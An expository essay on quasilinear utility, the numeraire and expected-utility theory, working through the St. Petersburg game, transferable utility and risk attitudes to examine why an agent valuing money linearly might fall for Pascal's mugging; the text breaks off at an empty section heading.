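# Quasilinear utility, the numeraire, and unbounded rewards in expected-utility reasoning

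## Utility, lotteries and the unit of account

An agent with a quasilinear utility function gets a fixed amount of utility from each unit of one good, the numeraire, in addition to the utility it gets from everything else. If the agent maximises expected utility and the numeraire has no upper limit, a stranger can persuade it to hand over its money by promising a large enough reward, provided that the probability it assigns to the promise being kept does not fall as the promised reward grows.

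Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue whose victim values happy days of life without limit. Economists routinely use quasilinear functions to study consumer demand and design auctions without running into this problem, so the trouble must come from something else in the argument or from the way its parts combine. Most of those parts are standard theory, but "utility" has two senses in that theory that are easy to confuse.

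### Ranking outcomes and ranking lotteries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller choosing a holiday in Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff, who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. Her ranking is complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or ranks them equally. It is transitive if, whenever one option is at least as good as a second and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of options can be represented by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better options. For Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, the numbers could be 1, 2 and 3, or equally 1, 2 and 900.

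Ordinal utilities only rank the options, so their averages are meaningless. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which seems to favour the first gamble. Changing the best outcome's utility from 5 to 10 preserves the ranking of the four outcomes, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5 and so reverses the comparison.

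Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got more informative numbers by asking about preferences between lotteries. Suppose the traveller finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok has to sit at 3/4. On a scale that runs from 1 to 5 it sits at 4. The zero point and the size of the unit are free choices, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but her preferences fix everything else. A function of this kind is an expected-utility index: its probability-weighted average ranks lotteries. For a lottery that gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the average is

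EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, consider a coin toss that pays 10 dollars on heads and costs 1 dollar on tails. The bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5, against 0 for declining, so an expected-utility maximiser takes it. They explicitly assume that the person values each dollar the same whether richer or poorer. Without this assumption, the dollar amounts could not stand in for utilities.

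### What the axioms settle

It is not obvious that a sensible person should rank lotteries by the average of any quantity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended the practice with a theorem about preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives a compact version that rests on four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which here apply to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone with circular preferences will pay a little to swap C for A, then trade A for B and B for C, and end up where they began with less money.

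Under the third axiom, continuity, if Bangkok is better than Amsterdam and worse than Cardiff, then some lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff is exactly as good as Bangkok. The fourth axiom is independence. If a coin toss gives a person their choice of lottery P or lottery Q on heads and a fixed consolation prize on tails, someone who prefers P to Q should still choose P, because the choice makes no difference on tails.

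A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is an index u whose expected value ranks lotteries as that person does. Any other index whose expected value gives the same ranking equals a·u + b, where a is positive. Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem in 1954 for cases where the probabilities aren't given, such as a stranger's promise, and the person has to rely on credences, or degrees of belief.

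The theorem does not determine the shape of the index. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk*, a set of graduate lecture notes, contrasts an index u with its square root. The two rank sure outcomes identically, since the square root of a bigger number is bigger, but they can rank lotteries differently. One example is a choice between 25 dollars for certain and an even chance of 64 dollars or nothing. A person whose index is the number of dollars prefers the gamble, which averages 32. A person whose index is the square root of the number of dollars prefers the sure sum, which scores 5, while the gamble averages 4. Both satisfy every axiom, so the theorem gives no ground for calling either of them irrational, or for assuming that a person who prefers more money to less has an index that is linear in money.

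The literature disagrees on whether the utility index must have a ceiling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* states that the axioms imply one, because continuity rules out any outcome or lottery of infinite value. Hájek and Jackson hold that continuity is consistent with an index that has no ceiling. The answer depends largely on which lotteries the axioms cover. If they cover every lottery with infinitely many possible prizes, an index without a ceiling gives some lottery infinite expected utility, which violates continuity, so the index must have a ceiling. If each lottery has only finitely many prizes, every expected utility is finite and the problem does not arise. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, took an intermediate approach, extending the classical theorems to many lotteries with infinitely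 many prizes, including normal distributions, without requiring a ceiling.

This matters less for the mugging than it might seem. The victim faces a lottery with two outcomes: the mugger keeps the promise or breaks it. A person with an unbounded utility index can hand over the wallet without violating any of the four axioms.

### Prices in one unit

A numeraire is the good people use as the unit for expressing the value of everything else. Suppose a loaf of bread costs 2 francs, a bottle of wine 8 francs and a metre of cloth 24 francs. If wine is the numeraire, the bread costs a quarter of a bottle and the cloth costs three bottles. The wine costs one bottle, because the price of the numeraire in terms of itself is always 1. If bread is the numeraire, the bread, wine and cloth cost 1, 4 and 12 loaves. The cloth costs twelve times as much as the bread whether the prices are in francs, bottles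 or loaves.

A unit of account can also measure what things are worth to one person. Someone who would give up at most two bottles of wine for a theatre ticket values the ticket at two bottles, whatever its price. In Bostrom's dialogue the unit is a happy day of life, and the ten livres in the victim's wallet are worth one such day to him.

Using wine as the unit of account does not imply any particular attitude to risk. A person who can price anything in bottles may still prefer 50 bottles for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. A person who is risk-neutral in the numeraire is indifferent between the two, and more generally between any lottery over bottles and its average number of bottles for certain. That person's utility index is linear in m, the amount of the numeraire. Since the index's scale and zero point are arbitrary, one can write it as u(m) = m.

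This index is unbounded above, meaning that for any number, some amount of the numeraire has a higher utility. It is also unbounded below if m can fall without limit, as it might with debts or days of suffering. Each amount m still has a finite utility, equal to m. An index can therefore be unbounded without assigning infinite utility to any outcome, which would be more troublesome.

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that one should bet on God's existence, and modern versions of Pascal's Wager give salvation infinite utility. Hájek and Jackson explain why this breaks the continuity axiom. If someone prefers salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing, continuity requires that some gamble between salvation and nothing be exactly as good as the dollar. No such gamble exists, because any probability of salvation above zero gives the gamble infinite expected utility, which makes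 it better than the dollar, and a probability of zero makes it worse.

With u(m) = m and a finite prize, the difficulty disappears. A one-in-a-million chance of a million units is exactly as good as one unit for certain, a smaller chance is worse, and a larger one is better. The mugger in Bostrom's dialogue says his powers are "strictly finite" after his victim confesses to doubts about the mathematics of infinity. A finite prize can be just as persuasive. Hájek and Jackson observe that Pascal's argument only has to reach a finite audience. If every member of it gives God's existence some positive probability, one of those probabilities is the smallest, and a large enough finite reward makes up for it and for all the larger ones.

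### The St. Petersburg game

Mathematicians found problems with valuing money linearly as early as the eighteenth century. Nicolas Bernoulli raised the problem in a 1713 letter about a game with a die, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin game in 1728. Nicolas's cousin Daniel published the coin version in St. Petersburg in 1738, in a Latin paper that appeared in English as Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*.

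Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two ducats if it happens on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats. Every possible toss therefore adds half a ducat to Paul's expected winnings:

½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

Paul's expected winnings are infinite, but half the time he wins only one ducat, and three times in four he wins no more than two. Nicolas thought any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats.

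Every prize is finite, and the expected value is infinite only because it sums infinitely many finite terms. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show step by step how a linear utility index leads to this result. Their character Lin values money linearly and is risk-neutral. She plays for prizes twice as large as Paul's, so each toss is worth a dollar to her. A shortened game that stops after n tosses, and pays nothing if heads has not come up by then, is worth exactly n dollars to her. The full game never pays less than the shortened one and might pay more, so for every n it is worth more than n dollars to her. Lin would therefore buy a ticket at any finite price.

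Daniel Bernoulli faulted earlier writers for assuming that a gain always brings utility in proportion to its size. He gave the example of a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying twenty thousand ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for nine thousand, though its average payout is ten thousand, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. The gamble has a different value for each man because an extra ducat brings each a different amount of utility.

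Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, rather than constant as in linear utility. If x is wealth and y is utility, then dy = b·dx/x for some constant b, and integrating gives utility as a logarithm of wealth. Doubling a fortune therefore adds the same utility whatever its initial size.

The effect on the game is easy to check for a player who owns nothing. Take logarithms to base 2. Prizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ducats have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the expected utility is

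½·0 + ¼·1 + ⅛·2 + 1/16·3 + … = 1.

The game's expected utility is 1, which is the utility of two ducats, so the game is worth two ducats to this player. The prizes double at each step, but their utilities rise by only one while the probabilities halve, so the expected utility is finite. For a player with wealth a, the game is worth √(a+1) · ⁴√(a+2) · ⁸√(a+4) · … − a ducats. Bernoulli put this at about three ducats for someone who has ten, four for someone who has a hundred, and six for someone who has a thousand. Paying twenty would make sense only for someone extremely rich.

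Cramer had reached similar answers ten years earlier, in a letter that Bernoulli quotes. He first treated every sum above 2²⁴ ducats, nearly 17 million, as no better than 2²⁴, which valued the game at 13 ducats. He also tried setting utility equal to the square root of money, which brought the value below three. The first utility function has a ceiling, but the square root and Bernoulli's logarithm do not, and Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that faster-growing prizes can make the expected utility infinite again without one. It is disputed whether this is a reason to insist on a ceiling. Shapley (1976), in *Lotteries and Menus*, argued that the St. Petersburg game leaves the question of unbounded utility open.

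Bernoulli thought the old rule worked well enough "in games of insignificant moment", because the relevant stretch of the curve is nearly straight when the stakes are tiny beside a person's wealth. This is probably why linear values for money look harmless in everyday cases. The error grows with the stakes. Under logarithmic utility, a man with 100 ducats who bets 50 of them on a fair coin is as well off as if he had less than 87 ducats for certain. If he starts with 200, taking the same bet is equivalent to losing only about six.

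A wealth effect is a change in what someone will pay or accept that comes from being richer or poorer. Lin has no wealth effects, so if her fortune doubled overnight, she would still put the same price on every gamble with a finite number of prizes.

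## Quasilinear preferences and how the numeraire prices everything else

Lin puts the same price on a gamble however rich she is. Quasilinear preferences have a similar feature for ordinary purchases, where people know exactly what they are getting. We can write a sure bundle as (x, m), where m is the amount of the numeraire and x is everything else the person cares about. The person's preferences are quasilinear if adding the same amount of the numeraire to two bundles never changes their ranking.

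Suppose someone is indifferent between having a theatre ticket and 10 bottles of wine and having 12 bottles and no ticket. If their preferences are quasilinear in wine, they are also indifferent between having a ticket and 110 bottles and having 112 bottles and no ticket. The ticket is worth two bottles to them in both cases.

Many reasonable preferences lack this shift property. For example, a person who ranks bundles (x, m) by the product x·m is indifferent between (1, 12) and (2, 6). Adding 12 units of the numeraire to each bundle raises the products from 12 to 24 and 36, so the person now prefers the second bundle. This person will give up more of the numeraire for an extra unit of x when they are richer.

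On a graph with x on the horizontal axis and the numeraire, m, on the vertical axis, an indifference curve joins bundles that a person finds equally good. The lecture *Consumer Preferences* explains that quasilinear preferences have indifference curves that are parallel along the numeraire axis. The vertical gap between any two curves is therefore the same at every x.

### One curve fixes the rest

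In *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, Kaneko and Wooders derive the quasilinear utility function from four conditions: the person's ranking is complete and transitive, more of the numeraire is always better, some amount of the numeraire makes up for any change in x, and the shift property holds.

The proof is short. Pick any reference point x₀, such as having no x at all. For each x, let v(x) be the amount of the numeraire that, together with x₀, is exactly as good as x with no numeraire. By the shift property, (x, m) is then exactly as good as (x₀, v(x) + m) for every m. To compare two bundles, replace each with its equivalent at x₀. The replacements differ only in the numeraire, so the better bundle is the one with the higher value of

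v(x) + m.

The proof requires only one indifference curve, because the others are the same curve shifted by a constant amount of the numeraire. Suppose a person has 50 units of the numeraire and no x, and considers every bundle on the first curve below equally good. At each x, the amount by which the numeraire falls below 50 is v(x), which here equals 10√x. Adding 30 units of the numeraire to every bundle on the first curve gives the second.

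| x | m on the first curve | v(x) | m on the second curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| 9 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 16 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 25 | 0 | 50 | 30 |

Other functions, such as the cube of v(x) + m, rank sure bundles the same way, but v(x) + m is convenient because it measures utility in units of the numeraire.

### Demand that does not depend on income

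Suppose a unit of x costs one unit of the numeraire, and a person with v(x) = 10√x has an income of 100. After buying x units they have 100 − x left, so their utility is 10√x + 100 − x. Another unit of x adds about 5/√x to v and costs 1. The person keeps buying until the two are equal, at x = 25. The twenty-fifth unit adds about 1.01 to v, and a twenty-sixth would add about 0.99. The 25 units are worth 50 to the person and cost 25, leaving a surplus of 25.

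Income played no part in finding the best quantity. With an income of 1,000, the person would still buy 25 units of x and keep the other 975 units of the numeraire. This is what economists mean by saying that quasilinear preferences have no wealth effect on the demand for x. As long as the person's income is at least 25, their utility is their income plus 25, so the opportunity to buy x at this price is worth 25 units of the numeraire to them.

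A person with an income of 16 cannot afford 25 units. If they cannot borrow, they spend all their income on x and get 16 units, which give them a utility of 40. Another unit of income would buy another unit of x and add about 1.23 to their utility. With an income of 4, it would add about 2.36. Below an income of 25, demand for x rises one for one with income, and an extra unit of income adds more utility for a poorer person, even though the utility function is quasilinear.

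*A Note on Demand in the Quasilinear Model* works through a similar case, with v(x) = √x and a price of p. Anyone with wealth of at least 1/(4p) buys 1/(4p²) units, and anyone poorer spends everything on x. The usual way to avoid this complication is to let the numeraire go negative, which is like borrowing to pay for x. In the example above, the person with an income of 16 would borrow 9, buy 25 units of x, and get a utility of 50 − 9 = 41 instead of 40.

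The absence of wealth effects thus depends on which amounts of the numeraire are possible. Kaneko and Wooders let m be any real number and treat it as a gain or loss from the person's initial holding. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) likewise interprets negative money as borrowing and assumes that no credit limit prevents it. Using every real number is mathematically convenient, but it also removes any upper limit on m. Ordinary consumer theory has little use for amounts larger than an entire economy, but the mugger's promise depends on them. Allowing such amounts in the model does not show whether any real good could come in them.

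The 2021 paper also gives an exact condition, called cyclical monotonicity, for choices to be consistent with quasilinear preferences. A shopper violates it by buying a large bottle of oil on Monday, when a small one costs 5 francs less, and the small one on Tuesday, when it costs only 3 francs less. If their preferences are quasilinear in money, Monday's choice implies that the large bottle is worth at least 5 francs more to them than the small one, and Tuesday's choice implies that it is worth at most 3 francs more, so no function v can satisfy both. A shopper with wealth effects could make both choices with the same preferences if they were richer on Monday.

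### One measure of gains and losses

The most a person would pay to get something and the least they would accept to give it up both measure its value to them, but the two amounts can differ when there are wealth effects. For example, if the person who ranks bundles by x·m has one unit of x and 100 units of the numeraire, they will pay at most 50 for a second unit of x, because 2 × 50 = 1 × 100. If they start with two units of x and 100 of the numeraire, they will want at least 100 to give one up, because 1 × 200 = 2 × 100. Under quasilinear preferences, both amounts equal v(2) − v(1).

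The same is true of price changes. If the price of x doubles from 1 to 2, the person with v(x) = 10√x buys 6.25 units instead of 25. The 6.25 units are worth 25 to them and cost 12.5, so their surplus falls from 25 to 12.5. If they can afford the purchases involved, they would pay up to 12.5 to prevent the increase, and a payment of 12.5 would fully compensate them for it. Buyers with the same v lose the same amount whether they are rich or poor.

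### Side payments

If two people have quasilinear utility functions with the same numeraire, a payment of 5 units of the numeraire from one to the other lowers the payer's utility by 5 and raises the recipient's by 5. Game theorists call this transferable utility, although only the numeraire changes hands.

Kaneko and Wooders describe three people choosing between two options by majority vote. Ann and Bob (the names are added here) each value the first option at 10 and the second at 0. Carol values the first at 0 and the second at 15. Without side payments, the three end up with either 10, 10 and 0 or 0, 0 and 15. With side payments, they can choose the first option and divide its total value of 20 as they like. For instance, Ann and Bob could each pay Carol 5, leaving the three with 5, 5 and 10.

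Carol could also pay Ann 12 to vote for the second option. Ann would then have 12 instead of 10, and Carol would have 3 instead of 0. Bob could respond with an offer of his own. However the 20 is divided, some pair of voters can do better by making a deal.

The total of 20 is an amount of the numeraire, and it does not imply that a unit matters equally to everyone's welfare. Kaneko and Wooders warn against reading transferable utility as a comparison of different people's welfare. A payment of 5 might deprive a poor voter of a week's food and go unnoticed by a rich one, but the arithmetic would be the same.

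Quasilinear preferences are sufficient for transferable utility but not always necessary. Chiappori and Gugl (2020), in *Transferable utility and demand functions*, study households that share some goods and consume others privately. They find that utility is transferable under a wider class of preferences, in which each member's utility rises linearly with their private spending, at the same rate for every member. Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?*, give a related condition for market games, which requires the utility a person can reach at given prices to be linear in income. Aumann (1960), in *Linearity of unrestrictedly transferable utilities*, proved that with at least three players, utility can be transferred without restriction if and only if each player's utility is linear in money. This equivalence does not hold for two players.

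Auction theory relies heavily on one-for-one payments. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges each bidder the loss that their participation causes the other bidders, measured in money. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2026), in *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, review the result that, when preferences are quasilinear, it is the only mechanism that allocates goods efficiently, gives bidders no reason to misreport their preferences, leaves nobody worse off for taking part and pays no subsidies. Without quasilinear preferences, it can be inefficient and can reward misreporting.

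### Everything has a finite price

A quasilinear utility function also implies that enough of the numeraire can make up for any loss. Suppose v is bounded, with values that never fall below L or rise above H. Replacing x with some other y can lower v by at most H − L. Therefore, for every x, y and m,

v(y) + m + (H − L) ≥ v(x) + m.

A payment of H − L is enough to compensate the person for any change in x. If x in the earlier example cannot exceed 10,000 units, 10√x lies between 0 and 1,000. A person who owns all 10,000 units would give them up for 1,000 units of the numeraire.

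*Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2023) uses this result to design penalties. In its example, a government consults a construction firm and an environmental organisation about a development project. The firm always wants to build and the organisation always wants to protect nature, so both have reason to misreport the likely damage. Banerjee and colleagues assume that utility is quasilinear in money and choose units so that v lies between 0 and 1 dollar. Each party then likes any decision at least as much as a different decision plus a fine of 1 dollar. This holds even if the organisation always prefers more environmental protection to less.

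If v is bounded, some single payment is enough to compensate for any change from x to y. If v is unbounded, each change still has a finite price, v(x) − v(y), but no single payment is enough for all of them.

A change in x has a finite price only if some amount of the numeraire makes up for it, and the shift property does not guarantee that such an amount exists. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a consumer with lexicographic preferences, who prefers the bundle with more of good 1 and considers good 2 only to break ties. Adding the same amount of good 2 to both bundles never changes this consumer's ranking, so the preferences are quasilinear in good 2. Yet no amount of good 2 makes up for a tiny loss of good 1. No utility function, quasilinear or otherwise, can represent these preferences. A person who puts their child's safety ahead of any amount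 of money could likewise satisfy the shift property without having a price for the child's safety.

Kazumura and colleagues list the compensation condition as a separate assumption, "possibility of compensation", and the lecture notes *Properties of Preferences* do much the same. The lecture *Consumer Preferences* instead derives it from continuity over bundles, which means that if one bundle is better than another, it remains better after sufficiently small changes to either. The idea of the proof, which the lecture leaves as an exercise, is to take away a person's flour a little at a time. One more unit of the numeraire is an improvement, so by continuity it outweighs a small enough loss of flour. A finite number of such losses uses up all the flour, and the shift property allows the payments to be added together, so the total payment is finite.

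This argument works for goods that people can have in any quantity, such as flour or leisure, but not for changes with no intermediate steps, such as the death of a particular person. A finite price for such a change is a substantive assumption about preferences, and anyone who writes utility as v(x) + m with a finite v for every outcome has already made it.

The numeraire must also be available in large enough amounts. If nobody can ever have more than 500 units, no payment can compensate for a loss worth 1,000. If the numeraire is unlimited, an agent with a quasilinear utility function will give up anything it has for a large enough payment. So far this applies only to payments that are certain to arrive, since the price of an uncertain payment also depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

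### Small purchases and enormous transfers

Few economists think people's preferences are exactly quasilinear in money. The usual defence is that the form is a good approximation when a purchase is a small share of a person's spending.

Friedman and Sákovics (2015), in *Tractable Consumer Choice*, illustrate this with John, who is deciding whether to buy a 100-dollar bottle of champagne. His lifetime income is 1 million dollars, and his utility from spending on the rest of his life is logarithmic, as in Bernoulli's theory. If we scale utility so that his last dollar is worth 1 unit before the purchase, it is worth about 1.0001 units afterwards. Treating the value of a dollar as constant therefore introduces an error of about one part in ten thousand. More generally, they show that the error is roughly proportional to the purchase's share of lifetime income.

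The idea that small purchases have small wealth effects goes back to Alfred Marshall. Vives (1987) made it precise in *Small Income Effects*, showing that under certain assumptions about preferences and prices, the response of demand to income shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of goods. With a hundred times as many goods, the response is about a tenth as large.

Hayashi (2013), in *Smallness of a commodity and partial equilibrium analysis*, points out a difficulty with this approach. A good has to be negligibly small to be completely free of wealth effects, but a consumer has no reason to care about such a good or pay anything for it. Hayashi solves this by treating goods as a continuum and defining willingness to pay as a density, much as a physicist can assign a density to a point that has no mass.

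These results support the approximation only for small amounts. Kaneko and Wooders say that payments must be small relative to incomes and that some applications of the theory ignore this restriction. The restriction can matter even in ordinary commerce. Kazumura and colleagues consider quasilinear preferences reasonable when payments are small but unrealistic in auctions of mines or radio spectrum, where bidders may pay enough to strain their budgets.

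The approximation works well for a sum as small as the ten livres in the victim's wallet, but the reward the mugger offers is far too large for it. With John's logarithmic utility, a gift of a billion dollars would add about 6.9 million units of utility. If every dollar were worth as much to him as his last one, the gift would add a billion units, about 145 times as many.

The success of quasilinear models in consumer theory is therefore no evidence that people value enormous rewards in this way, but it does not rule out an agent that does. An agent's preferences can satisfy the shift property exactly for amounts of any size, so quasilinearity need not be an approximation that fails when the promised reward is large enough.

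## When quasilinear preferences imply indifference to risk

The mugger's promise is a lottery, and v(x) + m only represents how the victim ranks sure bundles. Any increasing function of v(x) + m, such as its cube, ranks sure bundles the same way, but these functions can rank lotteries differently.

Kaneko and Wooders show that there are no other possibilities. If someone's preferences over sure bundles are quasilinear and their preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms, their index must be

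u(x, m) = f(v(x) + m)

for some increasing function f, which expresses their attitude to risk.

The phrase "an agent with a quasilinear utility function" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the agent's expected-utility index is v(x) + m itself, so f is linear and the agent is risk-neutral in the numeraire. It may also mean only that the agent's preferences over sure bundles have the shift property, which does not require f to be linear.

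Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, separates two assumptions that economists tend to run together. The first is in effect the shift property. The second, stronger assumption is that every unit of money adds the same amount of utility. His example compares the index x² + y, where y is money, with its square. Under either index, a person with 10 units of x values x at the margin at 20 units of money per unit. An extra unit of money always adds 1 to the first index, but it adds more to the second when the person already has more money.

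Choices between sure bundles can't distinguish the two indices, so Shubik uses gambles. Suppose the person keeps 10 units of x throughout. Under the first index, 2 units of money for certain are as good as a 20% chance of 10 units of money. Under the second, they are as good as a chance of about 19.2%.

### Three people who agree about everything certain

Lin, Logan and Eve all value x at v(x) = 10√x. Each person's total wealth in units of the numeraire, counting other goods at their value to that person, is w = v(x) + m. Lin, the risk-neutral player of the St. Petersburg game, has the linear index w. Logan has the logarithmic index ln w, and Eve has the exponential index 1 − exp(−aw) with a = 0.01.

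| Units of x | Numeraire | w | Lin's index | Logan's index | Eve's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60 | 110 | 110 | 4.70 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.632 |
| 0 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 4.55 | 0.613 |

They rank the three bundles in the same order. Each would need exactly 10 more units of the numeraire with the second bundle to find it as good as the first. If a unit of x costs one unit of the numeraire, all three buy 25 units of x when they can afford to. An economist could not tell them apart by their purchases, even after observing them for a lifetime.

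Now suppose that each holds the second bundle, so that w = 100, and can buy a ticket with a 50% chance of paying 100 units and a 50% chance of paying nothing. The highest price c that a person will pay makes buying the ticket exactly as good as refusing it:

½f(200 − c) + ½f(100 − c) = f(100).

For Lin this gives 150 − c = 100, so she pays up to 50. For Logan it gives (200 − c)(100 − c) = 100², so he pays up to 38.2. For Eve it gives exp(0.01c) = 2/(1 + exp(−1)), so she pays up to 38.0. Logan's and Eve's limits are close only because a = 0.01 makes her exactly as averse to small risks as he is at this level of wealth, and the gap would widen if both had more of the numeraire.

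| Wealth w | Lin pays up to | Logan pays up to | Eve pays up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| 200 | 50 | 43.8 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 48.8 | 38.0 |

Logan has a wealth effect on gambles but not on ordinary purchases. His buying and selling prices also differ for gambles, although quasilinear preferences make them equal for sure goods. At w = 100 he would pay up to 38.2 for the ticket, but if he were given it, he would want at least 41.4 to sell it. Lin's buying and selling prices are equal, and so are Eve's.

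At w = 100, all three respond differently to another bet, a coin toss that either doubles their total wealth to 200 or halves it to 50. Lin accepts because the average outcome is 125. Logan is indifferent because 200 × 50 = 100². Eve refuses because the bet is only as good to her as having 99.2 for certain. Harvey (1987) proves in *Special Conditions on Risk Attitudes* that a person who is indifferent to every such bet, whatever the multiple or level of wealth, must have a logarithmic index.

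The three indices also differ at the extremes. Lin's has no upper or lower limit. Logan's has no upper limit, but it is defined only when w is above zero, so it cannot describe someone whose debts may grow without limit. Eve's stays below 1 however rich she becomes, but falls without limit as she gets poorer.

Even Lin is indifferent to risk only in the numeraire. She values 16 units of x at 40 units of the numeraire, so a 50% chance of getting them is worth 20 to her, the same as 4 units of x for certain. She would rather have 8 units of x for certain than take this gamble, although the gamble also yields 8 units on average. Because she converts each outcome into the numeraire before averaging, any curvature in v still affects how she gambles with x.

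### Attitudes to risk that do not depend on wealth

Extending the shift property to lotteries is not enough to imply risk neutrality. The extended property is that adding the same amount of the numeraire to every outcome of two lotteries never changes their ranking. Logan's preferences lack this property because he grows bolder as he gets richer, but Eve's have it even though she is not risk neutral. Adding k units to every outcome multiplies each term exp(−aw) by the same positive number, exp(−ak), which cannot reverse a comparison between two averages.

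The classical result is that only linear and exponential indices have the extended property. The argument is short if f has a derivative. The functions f(w) and f(w + k) must rank all lotteries the same way, and two indices that do so can differ only in scale and starting point. Hence f(w + k) = A·f(w) + B, where A and B depend on k but not on w, and differentiating gives

f′(w + k) = A·f′(w).

Moving k units up the scale multiplies the value of an extra unit by the same factor from any starting point. If the factor is 1 for every k, f is linear. If it is below 1 for positive k, f is an exponential index like Eve's. If it is above 1 for positive k, f grows like exp(aw) and the person seeks risk. With a = 0.01, this person would pay 62.0 at any level of wealth for the ticket that is worth 38.0 to Eve.

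Pfanzagl calls the condition the consistency axiom in the primary source, *A general theory of measurement applications to utility* (1959). Pratt, in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964), and Kenneth Arrow reached the same conclusion by measuring risk aversion at each level of wealth. Their measure, −f″/f′, is constant exactly when f is linear or exponential. It is 0 for Lin, 0.01 for Eve and 1/w for Logan.

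Harvey compares the different technical conditions behind these proofs. Pratt and Arrow assumed that the index has two continuous derivatives and always slopes upwards. Pfanzagl assumed continuity and applied his axiom to a wide class of lotteries. Harvey needs only bets that win or lose a fixed amount h. For each h, he asks what chance of winning would make the bet just acceptable. With h = 100, Lin needs a 50% chance and Eve a 73.1% chance, whatever their wealth. Logan needs 63.1% when w is 200 and 52.5% when it is 1,000. If the required chance never depends on wealth, the index is linear or exponential, and Harvey does not have to assume that it is continuous. Continuity does matter if the test instead uses the sure amount that is exactly as good as an even-chance bet, because he constructs an index with jumps that passes this test but is neither linear nor exponential.

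The mathematics is older. *Utility and Means in the 1930s* (Muliere and Parmigiani, 1993) describes how Andrey Kolmogorov, Bruno de Finetti and, in a sense, Ramsey worked on averages and certainty equivalents. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that is exactly as good as the lottery. To find it, one applies f to each outcome, takes the probability-weighted average and then applies the inverse of f. Mathematicians call the result a "quasilinear mean", which has nothing to do with quasilinear preferences. Logan's quasilinear mean is the geometric mean, so his certainty equivalent for an even chance of 100 or 200 is the square root of 100 × 200, about 141.4.

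*Uniqueness of Nonextensive entropy under Renyi's Recipe* includes a theorem, matching Pfanzagl's, that such means are additive if and only if f is linear or exponential. For gambles, additivity means that two independent gambles together are worth the sum of their separate values. Eve would pay 38.0 for one ticket and 76.0 for two tickets with independent draws.

This result depends on the independence axiom. An agent could rank gambles by a suitable weighted average of Eve's certainty equivalent and a risk-seeker's, which is also additive, but *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) proves that such an agent violates independence. Among expected-utility maximisers, the extended shift property therefore still leaves Lin, Eve and the risk-seeker as possibilities.

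A condition on scaling the stakes can settle that choice. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) pairs the classical result with a second one, that multiplying every outcome by a positive constant multiplies the certainty equivalent by the same constant only if the index is a logarithm or a power function, which includes the linear index. Eve fails this test because she values an even chance of ending up with 100 or 200 the same as 138.0 for certain, but values an even chance of 200 or 400 at only 256.6 instead of 276. Logan passes it but fails the shift test, and only a linear index passes both.

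Kaneko and Wooders take a more direct route by adding risk neutrality as a separate axiom, stated for even chances of two amounts of the numeraire with x held fixed. This forces f to be linear. Set f(0) = 0 and f(100) = 1. An even chance of 0 or 100 is as good as 50, so f(50) = ½, and halving again gives f(25) = ¼ and f(75) = ¾. An even chance of 0 or 200 is as good as 100, so f(200) = 2. The same step gives f(400) = 4 and f(800) = 8, and it can be repeated indefinitely. Since f is increasing, the points in between must lie on the same straight line.

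The axiom is only about coin tosses, but it has consequences for enormous prizes because it covers tosses over sums of any size. A person could satisfy it for every sum they will ever handle and still have a utility index that flattens out beyond a billion units.

Kaneko and Wooders defend the axiom for people who repeatedly face similar situations, for sums that are small relative to their incomes, and who can borrow and lend freely. Such people can smooth out their gains and losses, so it makes sense for them to look only at the average. This is a good reason to use a linear index for the routine dealings of a merchant or an insurer. The argument is weak for a prize with odds of one in a quadrillion, because someone who took a million such gambles would still almost certainly win nothing.

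### Transfers among three people

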